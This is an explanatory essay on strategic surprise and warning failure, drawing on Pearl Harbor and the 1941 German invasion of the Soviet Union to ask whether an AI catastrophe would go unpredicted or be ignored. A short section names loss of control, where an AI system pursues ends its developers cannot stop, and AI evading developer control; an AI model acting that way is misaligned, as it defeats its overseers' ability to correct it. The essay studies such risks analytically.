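# Strategic surprise and warning failure as models for missing an AI catastrophe

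## Strategic surprise, warning failure and the question they raise about AI

A strategic surprise is an event that overturns the assumptions behind leaders' plans and catches them unprepared. The best-known cases are military: Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor that December, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on September 11, 2001, and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Intelligence scholars have studied such events since the early 1960s, largely to understand why leaders were unprepared even though, in most cases, investigators later found warnings in the files.

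Some of those warnings were very good. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that in December 1940 the admiral in charge of US naval forces in Hawaii wrote to Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. Fourteen months before the 2023 attack, officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, dismissed a report of Hamas's plan as "totally imaginative". The political scientist Richard Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, concluded from mid-twentieth-century cases that intelligence services usually do warn of surprise attacks, and that the attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the services.

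The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments have described in print how AI might cause a catastrophe. If one happened, would nobody have predicted it, or would some people have predicted it and been ignored?

### Surprise, signals and warning

Scholars first used "strategic surprise" only for military attacks. Arnold argues for a wider use in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*. Neither the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 nor anyone involved in the Soviet collapse set out to surprise Washington, but both events undermined the premises of American strategy as thoroughly as an attack could. Arnold defines a strategic surprise as an event that existing strategy took no account of, that calls the premises of that strategy into question, and that shifts the division of power among states. Strategy may have taken no account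 of the event because no warning came or because nobody responded to one, so a government can be warned and still suffer a strategic surprise. The definition also doesn't require an enemy, which matters for AI, where the harm might begin as an accident.

Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, borrows the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprises. In a situational surprise, the opponent does something unexpected that still fits the victim's picture of the world. In a fundamental surprise, that picture turns out to be wrong, including the victim's view of its own strength. Better reporting can prevent situational surprises but does much less against fundamental ones, because people interpret new reports through the picture they already hold.

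The terms "signal" and "noise" come from Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the founding study of the field. A signal is evidence that points to the danger that is actually coming. Noise is the irrelevant, contradictory or deceptive evidence around it. An opponent can add noise through deception, which means deliberately making the evidence point the wrong way. People forget the noise once they know the outcome, so the signals look much plainer afterwards than they did at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes the puzzle less strange, because an investigator who knows what happened will nearly always find a clue. Amy Zegart, an intelligence scholar at the Hoover Institution, notes that Washington had also received several false alarms about a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

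Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, its target, timing and method. Strategic warning is notice to leaders that a kind of danger is growing, well before anyone can say when or where it will strike. For example, a householder who hears that burglaries are rising in the area can fit lights and better locks without knowing that someone will try the back door on Thursday.

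Practitioners define these terms differently. Proctor (2024) found "surprisingly little consensus" among American intelligence agencies on how to define warning. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes an older habit of treating warning as a judgment that an attack is imminent, which is close to what Davis calls tactical warning. Copple adds an "operational" grade between strategic and tactical. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that Pearl Harbor and September 11 were tactical surprises by Davis's definitions. Before Pearl Harbor, for instance, Washington had long known of the general danger from Japan. The definitions used here are Davis's for the two grades of warning and Arnold's for strategic surprise, so both attacks count as strategic surprises that came after some strategic warning.

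### Five links from evidence to action

A warning has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the evidence usually has to pass through several people first. Copple uses a four-part chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken: a state's intelligence services collect or miss evidence of an enemy's action, analysts interpret the evidence, leaders decide whether to act, and the action they choose turns out right or wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) gives more weight to the middle of the process, where a correct warning has to get through an organisation and a leader has to take it seriously. Combining the two accounts gives a chain of five links. Suppose a burglar plans to enter a house by the back door while its owner is at work.

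1. Collect. A girl next door sees a man photographing the back doors along the lane. Had she been looking at her phone, there would be no evidence.
2. Interpret. She has to decide what he is. Surveyors have been in the street all week, and that is noise. If the burglar has put on a surveyor's jacket, that is deception.
3. Pass on. She tells her father, who has to tell the owner. He may forget, or feel that it is none of his business.
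4. Believe. The owner gets the message, but the same family has already raised the alarm twice this year over men reading the gas meter.
5. Act. The owner believes it, looks up the price of a new lock and decides to wait until payday.

A warning failure is a breakdown at any of these points. Because all five links have to hold, the chain can be less reliable than any one of them. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 59% of the time (0.9^5). If belief held only 30% of the time and the other links stayed at 90%, the chain would hold about 20% of the time. Perfect collection would raise that to 22%, while doubling the chance of belief would raise it to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters to know which link is weak before spending money on any of them.

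Real links affect one another. Ikani describes how effort at one link can do damage at another. Analysts who hurry a warning upward have less time to get it right, and analysts who want to persuade a busy minister may simplify it until it is no longer accurate. A correct warning can also come too late, as when it reaches the owner at noon, the burglar comes at one and the locksmith needs a day.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If the owner fits the lock and the burglar tries another street, nothing happens, and the neighbours' warning looks like another mistake. A false alarm here means a warning followed by no event, either because none was coming or because the warning prevented it. The owner usually cannot tell which. Ikani quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", which makes it harder to build a reputation for warning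 well.

### Four ways to be caught out

Failures that lead to surprise fall into four types, according to which link broke. "In charge" here means having the authority to act on the warning.

| What happened | Link that broke | In the burgled house |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw it | Collecting or interpreting | Nobody noticed the man, or everyone took him for a surveyor |
| Someone foresaw it and nobody in charge heard | Passing on | The girl guessed right and her father forgot |
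| Those in charge heard the warning and disbelieved it | Believing | The owner blamed nervous neighbours |
| Those in charge believed it and did nothing adequate | Acting | The owner was waiting for payday |

The essayist Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that falls outside past expectation, has extreme effects and seems explainable afterwards. Black swans belong in the top row. The policy analyst Michele Wucker uses "grey rhino" for a probable, high-impact threat that is visible in advance and neglected. Grey rhinos belong in the bottom two rows.

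Pure cases of the top row are hard to find, though the Arab revolutions that began in December 2010 come close. Arnold quotes an American official who said that two years of strategy sessions on the Middle East had never allowed for turmoil in Egypt. Hosni Mubarak, who had far more at stake, reportedly told President Obama a week into the protests that they would soon be over. But Arnold's review of past upheavals found that someone, inside or outside government, had typically foreseen at least the broad outline, so the claim that nobody foresaw an event is often true only of the people who had influence.

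September 11 shows how hard the lower rows can be to tell apart. On Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and officials received and believed it, but protective measures on the scale of the danger did not follow. That would put the case in the bottom row. But Davis also reports the view that officials believed the warning only at one level, without the conviction they would have had in a conclusion of their own. Ikani, drawing on other scholars, places the problem earlier, saying that the administration had built its security policy around missile defence and was not receptive to warnings about terrorists. The dispute depends on what counts as belief. If believing a warning means being willing to make the sacrifices needed to act on it, many cases in the bottom row belong in the row above. But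 a person can sincerely expect a burglary and be unable to afford a lock, so it seems better to keep the rows apart.

One government may also accept a warning that another doubts, so any judgment that a warning failed has to specify whose failure it was. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies described the coming attack in detail, and the Biden administration believed them. The French and German governments heard the same warning and doubted it, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons two decades before. The invasion caught the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service in Kyiv, and he had to leave by road.

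Large failures tend to involve breaks in several links at once. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the foreword at length. His list of what contributes to a government's surprise includes intelligence too secret to give to the people who need it, an alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. The table is best used to ask which break mattered most.

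### What would count as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe here means very large-scale harm caused by AI systems acting against human intent or by people using them. Most discussion concerns three forms. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues ends that its developers and users do not want, and they cannot stop it. In an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, a system supplies knowledge that the attackers lack. In an AI-driven attack on infrastructure, AI finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs power grids, hospitals or banks.

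California's SB 53 of September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 people is a low minimum, since a bad ferry accident could exceed it, and most writing about AI catastrophe concerns much larger harm.

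Experts already treat these dangers as more than hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts from over 30 countries helped shape, records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It also notes that reports of criminals and other attackers using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and detailed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the judgments of 272 experts, lists AI-enabled cyberweapons and chemical or biological misuse among its priority risks.

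### Unpredicted, or predicted and ignored

In Davis's terms, then, strategic warning of all three forms exists, though this doesn't quite rule out the top row of the table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) documents more than a decade in which AI capabilities arrived sooner than experts expected. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems published in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. Being wrong about the pace is a milder error than being wrong about the kind of danger, because the danger itself was still foreseen. But experts who misjudge what AI can do, and when, may also miss a danger that depends on an ability they had not considered. A passage in the 2026 expert study also raises the possibility that interactions among many autonomous systems could produce outcomes no single actor can predict.

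The answer matters because each failure calls for a different remedy. The main protection against a danger nobody has imagined is resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, such as backups, spare hospital capacity and the means to shut systems down. Better foresight also helps if it widens the range of dangers that planners consider. Schelling thought "a poverty of expectations" was a greater threat than clumsy reading of the evidence. When the knowledge exists but does not reach the people who need it, the remedy is a reporting channel. SB 53 creates one by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. When leaders do not believe warnings, they need to hear them from people they have reason to trust. Failure to act on a warning calls for money,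 authority and advance decisions about what evidence will trigger what response.

A wrong diagnosis misdirects effort. Better forecasts will change little if leaders already have good ones and discount them. A law like SB 53, which covers only "foreseeable" risks, may not apply if the real danger is one that nobody has described.

There is a case for resilience in every row. Davis cites scholars who argue that a government prepared for attack but without specific warning limits damage better than one with warning but no preparation. The lock works whether or not the girl was at the window. But Davis's householder has to buy it without knowing whether a burglar will ever come, and faces the expense, the inconvenience and some ridicule from the family.

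## Pearl Harbor and the theory of signals lost in noise, 1941 to 1962

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, shortly before 8 a.m. on Sunday, December 7, 1941. Congress published 39 volumes of hearings on the attack in 1946, so historians know unusually well which officials had which evidence, and when. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, began working through those volumes in the mid-1950s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Later writers still start from her explanation of the surprise, including those who think it is wrong.

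### What Washington and Hawaii knew

The two senior American commanders in Hawaii and their superiors in Washington all knew that an air raid on Hawaii was possible. In Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army forces responsible for protecting it in harbour. Their superiors were Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Kimmel wrote to Washington in February 1941 that he was preparing for a surprise attack by submarine, air or both. In March, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, who commanded the Army and Navy air forces in Hawaii, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without any warning from American intelligence.

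Army and Navy codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic traffic, under the code name Magic. On November 5 they translated Tokyo's order to its ambassador in Washington to get an agreement with the United States signed by the 25th. On November 22 Tokyo moved the deadline to the 29th and added that afterwards "things are automatically going to happen." *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, from the Navy's later inquiry, records that the President, the State Department and Stark received such translations daily, while Kimmel received only warnings based on them. The messages did not identify a target, and an official could reasonably take them to mean that Japan would break off the talks and advance into Southeast Asia. Stark took them much that way, writing to Kimmel on November 25 that he still thought Thailand, Indochina or the Burma Road the most likely target.

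On September 24 Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. A message of November 15, which Washington translated on December 3, asked for these reports at least twice a week and in greater secrecy. Intelligence officers in Washington had the request, but nobody sent it to Hawaii. It looks like a plan for bombing in hindsight, but Japanese officials were also asking about ships, aircraft or naval installations at Manila, Seattle, San Diego and Panama, and they had a reputation for collecting every scrap of information they could find. According to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the congressional findings by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, when Japanese officers listed after the war what information the attacking force had used, they left out the berthing reports.

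On November 27 Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch that he called a war warning in its first sentence. He wrote that Washington expected an aggressive Japanese move within days, and he listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land north of Malaya) and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii. Marshall sent Short a similar message ordering reconnaissance. A Department of Defense (1995) review found that Short thought the order was misworded. He put his forces on guard against sabotage. Short assumed that Kimmel's aircraft were searching the distant ocean, and Kimmel assumed that Short's radar, guns and fighters were on alert.

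American listeners could not read Japanese naval codes, so they followed the fleet by traffic analysis, working out from call signs and radio bearings who was transmitting and from where. On December 1 the Japanese navy changed its call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer told him there was no reliable information on four carriers. Kimmel accepted the estimate that they were probably in home waters and didn't tell Short they were missing. The estimate was plausible because ships in port may send nothing that a distant station can hear.

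From December 3, Washington and Kimmel knew that Tokyo had told embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. On December 6, according to the Hoover Institution, the FBI saw staff at the Honolulu consulate burning papers. Nearly every expert witness told Congress that such an order meant war. But the order did not show where Japan would attack, and it also covered London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila, which was consistent with an attack on British and Dutch territory. Kimmel received the news four times and did not pass it to Short. He later testified that he had not thought it "of any vital importance". Short testified that it would have affected him more than anything else. Short's staff had learned part of this by about December 3, though the evidence that they told him is disputed.

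Also on December 6, the FBI gave both services a transcript of a call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan, who asked about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. The two also discussed flowers, possibly as a code. The Navy set the transcript aside for its linguists, and Kimmel did not see it. Short saw it that evening, and he and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer who brought it was "too intelligence conscious".

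Early on December 7 Washington decoded a message instructing the Japanese ambassadors to deliver their government's reply at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Stark hesitated to send this on because he thought the Pacific bases were already alert. Marshall did send a warning, but the Army could not reach Hawaii by radio and the message arrived after the attack. Meanwhile, a destroyer and a patrol plane sank a small submarine off the harbour between 6:33 and 6:45, and the report reached the naval watch officer at 7:12, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Earlier submarine reports had proved false, so the Navy waited for confirmation and did not inform Short. At about 7:00 an Army radar crew detected aircraft more than 130 miles out. The officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California that morning.

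### Wohlstetter's explanation

Wohlstetter's argument starts from hindsight bias. Lists like the one above leave out nearly all the other information the same officers received. An officer who had the request for a grid of Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 also had similar requests about other ports and a good deal of accurate evidence that Japan was about to move south.

She then argues that officials resolved the uncertainty as they did because people fit new evidence to what they already expect. In 1941 the expected targets included Siberia, the Philippines and the Panama Canal, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her account, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would begin a war it could not hope to win. Lead and Gold (2019), a history blog, points out that planners also thought Japan was too weak to mount two major operations at once. This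 assumption was particularly damaging because it made Hawaii look safer with every report of troopships heading for Malaya. The reports were accurate signals of a real attack in the south, but they were noise for anyone trying to predict the attack on Hawaii.

Repeated warnings were also a problem. In the summer the Navy's war planners had forecast a Japanese attack on Siberia in August, and none came. On October 16 Stark warned the fleets that Japan might attack Russia, and possibly the United States and Britain. The next day he wrote privately to Kimmel that he did not personally believe the Japanese would "sail into us". More warnings followed on November 24 and 27. By the first week of December the commanders in Hawaii had been on guard intermittently for seven weeks, and each quiet week made the next warning easier to discount. Israel would face a more severe form of this problem in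 1973.

Finally, the services let very few people see Magic because they feared, with reason, that Japan would change its codes if it learned that the Americans were reading them. The Army sent none of the decoded messages to its commanders overseas because it did not trust its own codes, and its intelligence chief thought the Navy would tell Short. Stark and his head of war plans both thought Kimmel was receiving Magic, and in six months neither checked. Even the general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch in Washington had no access to it. Wohlstetter concludes that nobody at the centre had pieced the intelligence together.

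The evidence for this last step is very strong because it comes from records of who received what. It is less clear that sharing would have changed the outcome. Kimmel knew about the code burning and thought it unimportant, while Short read the Mori transcript and kept his plans for the evening. Both men later said that Magic would have transformed their view, but they were defending their reputations, and the congressional committee had doubts about what they would have done with it. In these two cases, the men's expectations seem to have mattered more than secrecy.

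Schelling centred his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted by SKMurphy, on what the American government expected in 1941. He wrote, "Rarely has a government been more expectant. We just expected wrong." He argued that a possibility planners have not studied looks strange to them, that they take what looks strange to be improbable, and that they see no need to study what is improbable. They therefore keep returning to a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely, which Schelling called a "poverty of expectations". He thought this happened because senior planners also have to negotiate with allies, fight over budgets and explain themselves to Congress and the public, which is easier with a few vivid dangers than with many subtle ones. He added that a good deterrent can make a superb target. Washington had kept the fleet at Hawaii to restrain Japan, and without the fleet, Hawaii would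 have had nothing worth the risk of an attack.

Hawaii fits Schelling's account imperfectly, because planners there had studied the possibility of such an attack. The *Critical Period* chapter of an Army board's report noted that the joint estimate for Hawaii, written in March, ranked air attack as the primary threat. Yet General Martin, who had helped to write that estimate, told the board that he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had. Writing a contingency down is evidently not enough to make people take it seriously months later, even the people who wrote it.

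### A model of when to warn

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model to find out how much a careful analyst could have learned from the evidence at the time. Their imaginary analyst works in the Navy's War Plans Division and starts on November 27. She believes that the Japanese carriers were in port at Sasebo the day before, and she hears nothing from them after that. Every twelve hours she revises her view of where they are and where they are going, projects when they could arrive, and decides whether to warn now or wait.

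Blum and Paté-Cornell used documents of the period to estimate a hypothetical intelligence analyst's starting beliefs about the Japanese carriers' next target. They then revised those beliefs to account for the breakdown of the US-Japanese talks and reports that Japan was forming two task forces.

| Possible target | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% |
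| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Kurile Islands | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Singapore and the Kra Peninsula | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Given these figures, the analyst should have been about 95% sure that the carriers would attack American forces. The Navy's actual analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies as the likely targets.

Then comes the silence. The model puts the chance of hearing nothing in a given half-day at 0.8 if the carriers are in home waters or far out in the Pacific, 0.5 if they are near one of the possible targets, and 0.2 if they are near China or Japan's mandated islands (Pacific islands that Japan governed), where American listeners expected plenty of chatter. Bayes' rule says how to revise a belief on new evidence:

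new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first possibility is true ÷ chance of it if the second is true)

Each silent half-day therefore multiplies the odds that the carriers are in mid-ocean rather than off the Philippines by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. But the probability of silence is also 0.8 in home waters, so silence cannot distinguish carriers in port from carriers halfway to Hawaii. As the silent days pass, the analyst finds it more and more likely that the carriers are either heading straight for Oahu or staying at home before an attack on Manila. Naval intelligence took the silence as a sign that the carriers were in port and gave too little thought to the possibility that they were heading for Hawaii.

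Even so, the analyst never thinks an attack on Oahu is likely. On December 5 she puts the chance of one within four days at about 0.5%, and by December 6 she puts the chance within seven days at 2.5%. She still issues a warning on December 2, when the probability is too small to show on the paper's chart, because her decision depends on costs as well as probabilities. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an unwarned strike on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001. The fleet needs two days' notice. The model also discounts costs by 1.5% a day, because American commanders thought that every week of delay left them better prepared. This discount gives the analyst a reason not to warn earlier than she must.

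The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If we ignore the discounting, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike that it would avert exceeds the cost of the alert divided by the cost of the strike, which is one in 100,000. If an alert instead cost a hundredth as much as the disaster, because sending the fleet to sea interrupts training, burns fuel and wears out crews, the threshold would be 1%. The half per cent chance on December 5 would then be too low to justify one. Blum and Paté-Cornell say that they found no record of how commanders weighed these costs, and that the figures rest on their own sense of history. An alert would also come later if the carriers were more likely to pause on the way, or less likely to keep silent in mid-ocean.

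The model does show convincingly that the most probable attack need not be the one most worth guarding against. A commander who considers only where Japan will probably strike would pick Manila and may neglect Hawaii. But the model cannot reveal that an analyst's starting beliefs are wrong, and it can warn only of attacks she has thought to include. The Army's list of likely Japanese objectives, drawn up in July 1941, did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because of warnings in several reports that Japan might act "unpredictably". An analyst working from the Army's list alone could have made all of the model's roughly 14,000 probability judgments correctly and still not have warned of Pearl Harbor.

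### Noise or missing evidence

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected the theory that the signals were lost in noise. In *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991), he argued that noise cannot hide a signal nobody has received. Japan's navy did not tell the diplomats its plan, so the plan never appeared in diplomatic messages, and wider circulation of Magic could not have revealed it. Kimmel made a similar defence in 1944, telling the Army board that no intelligence he had gave reason to expect an attack on Pearl Harbor.

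Sorting the evidence by what it pointed to supports much of this. The deadlines, the war warning and the burning of codes pointed to war but not to Hawaii, and the missing carriers could have been anywhere. Only the grid, the telephone call, the submarine and the radar contact concerned Hawaii specifically, and the last two came within an hour and a half of the bombs. Kahn therefore seems right about the place of the attack, at least until the last morning, with the grid as the main exception. Wohlstetter has a stronger case about the war itself, because there was ample evidence that it was coming and the commanders in Hawaii did not act on it adequately.

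Some of the missing evidence was already in American files. The Navy had intercepted Japanese naval messages throughout the autumn of 1941 but did not decrypt and translate them until 1945 and 1946, while Congress was investigating the attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that they included a November 27 order from Imperial Headquarters to the Striking Force, and that the Navy's liaison office for the inquiry apparently never received them. According to the foreword to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history published by the National Security Agency, the messages showed Japan assembling a large carrier force for an objective far from both Indochina and the Philippines. Parker argues that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to naval traffic. It is hard to be sure, because the translators of 1945 could draw on four years of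 wartime work on Japanese codes.

In the chain set out earlier, this was a failure to interpret evidence already collected. Parker attributes it to a shortage of codebreakers and linguists, rivalry between the services, and misplaced priorities that kept the codebreaking effort on diplomatic messages. Priorities depend partly on what people expect to find, so mistaken expectations can leave evidence unread as well as misread, and the two explanations are less opposed than they look.

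These accounts imply different spending priorities. The congressional committee tended to blame the handling of intelligence, and wanted the services to merge their intelligence agencies, keep skilled officers in the work for longer, and send commanders each important item with a judgment of what it meant. Wohlstetter doubted that any such system would produce certainty. She wanted officials to state their assumptions openly, so that new evidence could overturn them, and to prepare a range of responses limited enough to use on ambiguous evidence. Someone persuaded by Kahn would spend the money on better evidence, with more linguists for naval codes and legal access to the consul's commercial cables, which government regulations kept from the FBI, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, also puts precise, tactical intelligence ahead of better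 imagination or analysis, but he adds that leaders have to be receptive to it.

Better reading of the final clues would have achieved little by itself. Short's aircraft were on four hours' notice, so even if the radar contact at seven o'clock had been judged correctly, most of them would still have been on the ground at eight. A long-range air patrol to the north might have found the carriers a day earlier. The Japanese force had been tracking American patrol planes by their radio signals for several days, and its officers knew that the planes were all flying southwest. Kimmel had too few long-range aircraft to search in every direction. To send some north, he would have had to think an attack on Hawaii likely enough to take them off other work, and the patrol would have been looking for the same evidence that might have persuaded him.

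## The German invasion of the Soviet Union: warnings that were disbelieved

Joseph Stalin had far more evidence of a coming attack than the commanders in Hawaii, who had little that pointed to Hawaii itself. For six months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, spies, diplomats and border troops sent Moscow signs of an attack, and a few got the date right to within a day or so. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of former CIA officer David Murphy's book of the same title, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings to Stalin. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, but Hitler began moving his army east after conquering France in the summer of 1940. On June 22, 1941, about 3.5 million German and allied soldiers attacked. They encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops while the German air force destroyed Soviet aircraft on the ground.

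### The warnings and Moscow's replies

Richard Sorge, a Soviet military-intelligence agent in Tokyo, posed as a reporter for a German newspaper and was trusted by the German ambassador, Eugen Ott. On December 28, 1940, Sorge reported that if the Soviet Union acted against German interests, German forces could occupy its territory up to a line from Kharkov through Moscow to Leningrad. Officers in Moscow marked this "doubtful material" but thought Stalin should see it, according to *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy*, a Nippon.com article on Sorge's published telegrams. In May, he reported that 150 German divisions were ready (Oleson 2024, *Richard Sorge*). On May 30 he cabled that Berlin had told Ott to expect the invasion in the second half of June, and on June 1 that war would start around June 15. His superiors wrote on the June 1 dispatch, "Suspicious. To be listed with telegrams intended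 as provocations" (HistoryNet). None of these telegrams gives June 22, the actual date of the invasion, although popular accounts often credit Sorge with naming it.

The most direct warning came from Berlin. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security service, describes it in a memoir written in 1970 and translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015). In a message of June 16, a source in the German Air Ministry reported that Hitler had decided to attack on June 22. By Fitin's account, Stalin summoned him and the security commissar the next day and asked what kind of man had reported this. Fitin described the source as a well-informed opponent of the Nazis whom they had no reason to doubt. Stalin answered, "Disinformation! You are free to go." The two men cabled Berlin to have the message checked, but the invasion began before they had a reply.

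Fitin was writing 29 years later and may have remembered the message as more exact than it was. The historian Stephen Kotkin's essay *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, available on the website Anixneuseis, quotes the spies in Berlin as reporting that the German army had "completed all war preparations", which was alarming but gave no date for the invasion. Stalin's opinion of such reports is better documented. Kotkin's interviewer at the Hoover Institution (2018) said that Kotkin's biography of Stalin reproduces a report on which Stalin scrawled that it was disinformation, with an obscene instruction to its sender.

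Germany could not hide the build-up on the border. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian state list of documents, includes a June 5 report to Stalin on German, Hungarian and Romanian troops there, and a June 20 telegram from Sofia that gave June 21 or 22 as the possible date of a clash. Also on June 20, the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships in harbour were preparing to leave without finishing loading or unloading. Stalin ordered the port to let them go because holding them might give Hitler a reason for war, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

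Winston Churchill tried to convince Stalin of the danger from Hitler in 1940, but War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake* points out that Britain did not yet have evidence of a planned invasion. In April 1941 he sent Stalin a short message about German armoured divisions that had begun to move from Romania to southern Poland. British officials also gave Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, details of German troop concentrations that came from decoded signals, without telling him the source. On June 21 Maisky reported to Moscow that he still considered an attack unlikely.

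That evening a spy in the German embassy in Moscow reported that everyone there expected war during the night, and a German deserter said that the invasion was hours away. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man across to provoke a conflict. His senior commanders, Semyon Timoshenko and Georgy Zhukov, believed the deserter and persuaded Stalin to accept an order to disperse aircraft and secretly man the border fortifications. They left his office with the order at 10:20 p.m., but most frontline units never received it.

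### Why Stalin disbelieved them

Stalin's central belief was that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting. Germany had lost the First World War on two fronts, and it depended on Soviet grain and oil, which an invasion would put at risk. But Kotkin notes that Britain had no army on the continent, so a war in the east would not really have been a war on two fronts. Soviet military intelligence helped to hide this by wrongly estimating that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain, which made the German army look still committed to the west. In fact 154 divisions were in the east, close to the 150 that Sorge had reported in May. Murphy's book also prints two secret letters in which Hitler told Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain. Steury acknowledges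 that some may doubt the letters are genuine but finds them hard to dismiss.

Stalin also expected Hitler to make demands before attacking. German officials spread rumours that the army on the border was there to extort concessions, including a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Stalin found this easy to believe, since he had made demands of Finland in 1939 before invading it. He planned to negotiate until it was too late in the year to invade, which would give the Red Army another year to modernise. The rumours were very effective because they explained the troop build-up. Soviet agents kept reporting both that war was coming and that Germany would present an ultimatum, which suggested that war might still be avoided. Failed predictions of an attack also fitted Stalin's belief that Germany was bluffing. Weapons and Warfare lists at least fourteen predicted dates or periods, from "March 1941" to "June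 15–20", that had already passed by June 21.

Stalin also distrusted Britain. He reasoned, correctly, that the British wanted above all to see Germany and the Soviet Union at war. *Grand Delusion* (2013), a review of the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's book on the invasion, lists among his older grievances Britain's refusal to commit itself to a defence pact, its support for Finland, and its plans to bomb the Soviet oil fields at Baku. Some of his suspicion was still accurate in 1941. Anderson (2000), who also reviewed Gorodetsky's book, describes how British diplomats played on Soviet fears of a separate peace after Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Britain that May. The tactic probably made things worse, because if Stalin thought that Hitler would attack only after settling with Britain, hints of a settlement gave him a reason to watch London instead of the border.

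Stalin extended the same suspicion to his own agents. A former KGB official told The Japan Times that Stalin had believed since 1936 that Sorge was a double agent working for Germany (*Stalin felt Sorge was Nazi spy in 1938*, 2000). When the Soviet ambassador in Berlin finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin concluded that someone had fed the ambassador disinformation and called him "not such a smart fellow".

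Stalin's subordinates had good reason to agree with him. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow recalled nearly all its intelligence chiefs abroad, and many of them fell victim to the purges. Steury cites two heads of military intelligence from Murphy's book. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Other officials reported the facts accurately but added a reassuring conclusion. On June 2 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, described the German deployments to Stalin in detail, then added that if Germany really wanted war with the Soviet Union, it would probably reach an agreement with Britain first.

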